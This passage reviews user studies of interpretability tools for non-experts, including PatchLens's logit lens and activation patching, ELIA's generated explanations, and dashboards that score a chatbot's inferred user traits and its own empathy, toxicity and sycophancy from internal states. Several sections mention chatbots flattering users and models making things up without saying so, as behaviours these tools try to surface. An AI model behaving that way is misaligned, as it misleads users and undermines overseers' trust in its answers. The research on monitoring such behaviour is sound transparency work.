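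Cho and colleagues compared the tool with a blog post about GPT-2 and a popular series of videos, after removing material that wasn't about how transformers generate text. They recruited 90 people online who were interested in the subject but reported little familiarity with generative AI. Each person studied one of the three for up to 45 minutes and then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions on topics such as what queries, keys and values do.

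People who had used the tool answered about five of the seven questions correctly (73.3%), significantly more than either of the other groups. On the questions about attention, their lead fell just short of statistical significance. Video viewers rated their own understanding about as highly as tool users did, but scored no better than blog readers. This is a further reason not to rely on ratings of understanding like those in Truss and colleagues' study of captions.

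The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that people learned more about how models work from the tool than from a blog or video. However, Cho and colleagues excluded 38 of the 128 people who began, some for rushing and others for failing simple questions about their material. These questions differed between groups, so the exclusions may have removed more weak learners from one group than from another.

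Participants still wanted to know what attention was for. One wrote, "I'd love to see how multiple heads collaborate in making predictions," and asked whether heads specialise or agree on key words. Users can't find this out from the tool because it shows a head's weights but not what would happen without that head. Cho and colleagues suggest adapting researchers' attention displays for beginners, which would at least let users compare more heads.

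### Reading and swapping internal states

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lets lay users run experiments on a model's internal states rather than its attention heads. An internal state is the list of numbers at one token position after one layer. *PatchLens* combines a technique for reading these states with one for swapping them.

PatchLens reads the model's internal states with a technique called logit lens. A model normally converts only the states after its last layer into probabilities for the next token. Logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, as if each were the last. PatchLens shows the results in a grid with a row for each input token and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the top-ranked word, and clicking on it opens a longer list.

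For example, a user can run Llama-3.1-70B on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". In the cell for "Tower" at layer 20, the top-ranked word is "France", and "Paris" is third. Information about the tower's location is therefore present at that position, several tokens before the model has to name the city.

A word's top rank at one layer doesn't establish that the model uses that information, because a later layer may overwrite it. The model may also rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked word. Attention weights have a similar limitation.

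The swapping technique, activation patching, tests whether a state affects the answer. It requires three runs:

1. The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and predicts "Paris". The program saves the internal states.
2. The model processes "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts "Rome".
3. The model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the program replaces one of its states with a state from the same layer of the Eiffel Tower run.

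In PatchLens, the user replaces a state by dragging a cell from one grid to the other. If the user drags the "Tower" cell at layer 20 onto "um", the last token of "Colosseum", the prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris". However, the cell is labelled with its top-ranked word, "France", which gives only a rough idea of what the state contains.

A single swap supports only a narrow conclusion, because the model may also store the tower's location elsewhere, and a different pair of prompts may depend on a different layer. Researchers usually repeat the swap across many layers, positions and prompts before drawing a general conclusion. PatchLens allows only one swap at a time to keep the idea simple.

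### The workshop with philosophy students

Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students who had no background in machine learning research. The students learned logit lens in a programming notebook and then used it on their own questions. Ten completed the exercise, and nine of them found signs of potentially interesting behaviour.

One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers. The student asked the model to continue the list "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked high in several layers, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". A user who saw only the final answer would not have seen "steward". But the student didn't know how to draw a general conclusion from this, and one prompt can't show whether the model has a stereotype or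 whether "steward" affects its answers.

The students also found the grid difficult. Ten of the 13 said they were slightly or not at all familiar with heatmaps, and many were confused that the model predicts at every position in the text, not only at the end. Some became less confident that they could explain how a model generates text. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as the students becoming more realistic about what they knew, because the same students were making competent observations. Several students wanted to test whether the model used what logit lens revealed, which is why PatchLens includes swapping.

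### PatchLens compared with Transformer Explainer

Lincroft and colleagues then randomly assigned online participants with no formal background in AI to PatchLens or Transformer Explainer. The 61 people who remained after exclusions followed a guided lesson, answered questions about their experience and took a 13-question test on how language models work.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
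|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 people | 1 person |
| Median mental demand (0–10) | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned difficulty with the controls | 35% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 10% | 45% |

The trial didn't establish which tool teaches more. Transformer Explainer users averaged 1.22 more correct answers than PatchLens users, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 fewer to 2.78 more. A large advantage for PatchLens is therefore unlikely. About a quarter of the gap came from one question whose answer options all mentioned the model's "weights", a term the PatchLens lesson didn't teach. Nobody took the test before using a tool, so the scores don't show how much either group learned.

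The clearest difference was that PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. Many adapted questions from the lesson. One user entered "the capital of australia is", and another tested the model's memory by asking for their mother's name and adding "I told you yesterday".

The design of the tools explains part of this difference. PatchLens does nothing until the user runs a prompt, and each part of its lesson suggests that users try one of their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already loaded, and nine of its 29 users never ran a prompt. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that people explore more when a tool has shown them what kinds of questions to ask. That is plausible, but the trial compared two complete tools and didn't test the example questions separately.

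PatchLens users also reported significantly less mental effort, and they complained more often about the controls than about the concepts. One user spent a long time on swapping and doubted that it had worked. Such doubt is hard to avoid with this technique, because a swap can leave the answer unchanged. A beginner may then assume that the tool is broken, where a researcher would learn that the replaced state wasn't enough to change the answer.

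### Generated text beside technical displays

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* presents a tool that keeps the technical displays and adds a written explanation to each one. The tool analyses OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and a second model takes the resulting charts as input and describes them.

Users see three pages. The first is a heatmap of attributions between the input tokens and the tokens the model wrote. The second places the prompt on a three-dimensional map of tasks, where "The capital of France is" scores highly for the category "country capitals". The third is a graph of patterns that become active in successive layers, with generated labels such as "geographical knowledge".

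The 18 computer science students rated the heatmap lowest for ease of use, with a median of 3 out of 5, even though it came with generated text. They gave the task map a median of 5 for clarity. In interviews, students said abstract, static displays such as heatmaps were confusing, and many felt overwhelmed by the main graph.

Beginners averaged 95% on the three multiple-choice questions about each page, and the most experienced students averaged 100%. The paper takes this as a sign that the generated text helped beginners catch up. But every student saw the text, so there was no group without it for comparison, and the scores may be high because the questions were easy. Students also often relied on the person running the session for context. The trial measured whether they could read the displays, which is a step towards understanding a model or judging its answer but doesn't show that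 they could do either.

ELIA also checks the generated text against the data and reports that 181 of 204 claims (89%) about the attribution heatmaps passed. However, a claim can pass without being fully tested. One explanation stated that the word "of" ensured that the model understood the context and answered "Paris". The program marked this as verified because the attribution score for "of" was above a threshold, which does not show that the word had the effect described.

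### Dashboards of what a chatbot infers about its user

A dashboard can show users a few internal measurements, each with an everyday name. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) introduces TalkTuner, which displays estimates of the user's age, education and other characteristics beside the conversation. Small classifiers, called probes, make these estimates from the chatbot's internal states. Users can change the estimates, which alters the internal states and can change the chatbot's replies.

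The estimates also change as the conversation continues. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, describes how a greeting like "Hi, how are you?" might move the age estimate from child to adolescent or adult, and how mentioning a transistor radio might move it to older adult. A user who gets an oddly simple answer could check whether the chatbot's age estimate is "child", correct it and ask again.

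Chen and colleagues' trial had 19 participants, mostly from science or technology. It measured their attitudes to the dashboard and the accuracy of its estimates. It had no scored test of whether people understood the model better or judged its answers more accurately. Still, users can test whether an assumption matters by changing the estimate and comparing the replies, without knowing what an internal state is.

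### Dashboards of a chatbot's character

Two later trials used a similar dashboard to describe the chatbot instead of the user. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) displayed traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user). Each trait is a wedge in a ring, and a longer wedge means a stronger trait.

The researchers instructed a model to respond with empathy and then without it, and averaged its internal states in each case. They subtracted the second average from the first to get the direction that corresponds to empathy. For example, if each state had only two numbers, averages of (3, 2) with empathy and (1, 1) without it would give a direction of (2, 1).

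The program then measures how far a new state extends in that direction. The formula in the researchers' later study is

score = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

Here a is the new state and v is the direction. For a state of (1, 3), the score is (1 × 2 + 3 × 1) / (2² + 1²) = 5/5 = 1. A state of (−1, 2) scores 0. Real states have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

In the 2025 trial, 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot meant to give emotional support, then talked to it for ten minutes. About half saw the trait display. They rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, but they didn't revise their instructions more often than the others or feel more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. The two groups' chatbots ended up with similar traits.

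They did report more trust in the chatbot, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13. However, trust changed by a similar amount in both groups during the session, so some of this gap may have existed at the start. If the display increased trust, it did so without measurably improving how well people designed the chatbot or predicted its behavior.

All participants also predicted their chatbot's traits before anyone saw the display. They expected more honesty and less sycophancy than the scores from its internal states indicated. Karny and colleagues suggest that users need help because of these errors, but acknowledge that converting participants' ratings to the scores' scale may have exaggerated them.

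The scores also varied in reliability. The researchers wrote instructions that asked for different levels of each trait and checked how well the scores followed those levels. The requested level explained between 73% and 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity. The score for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, was the least reliable, with only 34% explained. This trait is the most relevant to users deciding whether to believe an answer.

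### A dashboard that updates during the conversation

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports a trial of a new version with 246 people. This version covers six traits, including empathy, sycophancy and how romantic the chatbot is, but not hallucination. One group saw a display that changed after every message, because a chatbot's behaviour can drift during a long conversation. A second group saw a fixed display, and a third saw none.

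Participants read the instructions that set a chatbot's character, predicted how it would behave, talked to it and evaluated its behaviour. Each person did this with two chatbots, a helpful assistant and a role-playing character. People who had a display, either fixed or updating, made better predictions and evaluations than those without one, and were less overconfident about their ability to predict the chatbot. The updating display worked better than the fixed one.

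People with a display did better than people without one by 0.36 standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person with a display did better than about 64% of people without one. This modest gain is the best evidence so far that lay users can learn something useful about a particular chatbot from its internal states. The trial measured something close to simulatability, not whether people can tell when the chatbot is wrong.

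A result like this depends on what counts as the correct rating. In the 2025 trial, the researchers treated the scores from the internal states as correct, so someone who copies an accurate-looking chart will appear to understand the chatbot even if the chart is wrong.

The new scores have some independent support. The level of a trait requested in the instructions explained at least 90% of the variation in scores for all six traits. Three people also judged a sample of these instructions, and their ratings differed from the intended level by an average of about one point on a ten-point scale. But this check used chatbots that had been told how to behave, so it doesn't establish that the scores would detect a chatbot that becomes sycophantic without being told to, which is when users would most need a warning.

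### Translating internal states into sentences

Dashboards can show only the traits their designers chose. Natural language autoencoders instead describe an internal state in ordinary sentences. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains that a verbaliser writes a description of the state, and a reconstructor tries to recover the original numbers from it. The closer the reconstruction, the better the description scores.

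In the Canberra example, a verbaliser might write: "A question about the capital of Australia. The answer is Canberra, the largest city." The last detail is false, but if it doesn't affect the reconstruction, the score doesn't penalise it. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that every claim in the description is true.

The scoring doesn't require the text to make sense to people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the developers have to keep the descriptions in fluent English by other means, including a penalty during training. Fluency makes the descriptions readable but could also make an invented detail more convincing, as with the captions that GPT-3.5 wrote for highlights.

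*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also puts more unsupported details in them. A reader could therefore learn more about the model from a later version while reading more false statements about it.

The method could still provide information that a self-explanation omits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the descriptions reveal that a hint misled a model or that the model made something up without saying so. Using states from several layers and positions improved the results, and the number of false claims also fell. All of the results improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training.

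No published trial seems to have given these descriptions to lay readers. Existing tests measure how much information the descriptions contain, but not whether a person without other evidence can tell the true claims from the invented ones. A trial could test whether a description helps readers understand a particular answer by mixing questions where a hint is known to have changed the model's answer with questions where it had no effect. Readers would see a description of the model's state and say whether the hint had mattered.

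### From learning about models to judging answers

Lincroft and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether understanding how a model generates text makes people more careful with its answers. In one study, a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails didn't reduce how often people followed its wrong recommendations, but made them ignore more of the right ones. In another, a two-hour workshop made students more accurate at judging a model's responses and better at rewording their questions. The lessons differed in more than length, so these results don't show which part of the workshop helped.

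The PatchLens test included two ideas directly relevant to using a chatbot, that a confident answer may be wrong and that a model generates an answer instead of retrieving it from a store of facts. Both were among the three topics on which PatchLens users scored lowest and most overrated their understanding. Watching words appear layer by layer may not teach people these points unless the lesson also compares the model's answers with the facts.

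Both trials of the teaching tools tested people immediately after a single session. Neither tested whether people could later apply what they had learned to an ordinary chatbot, without seeing its internals.
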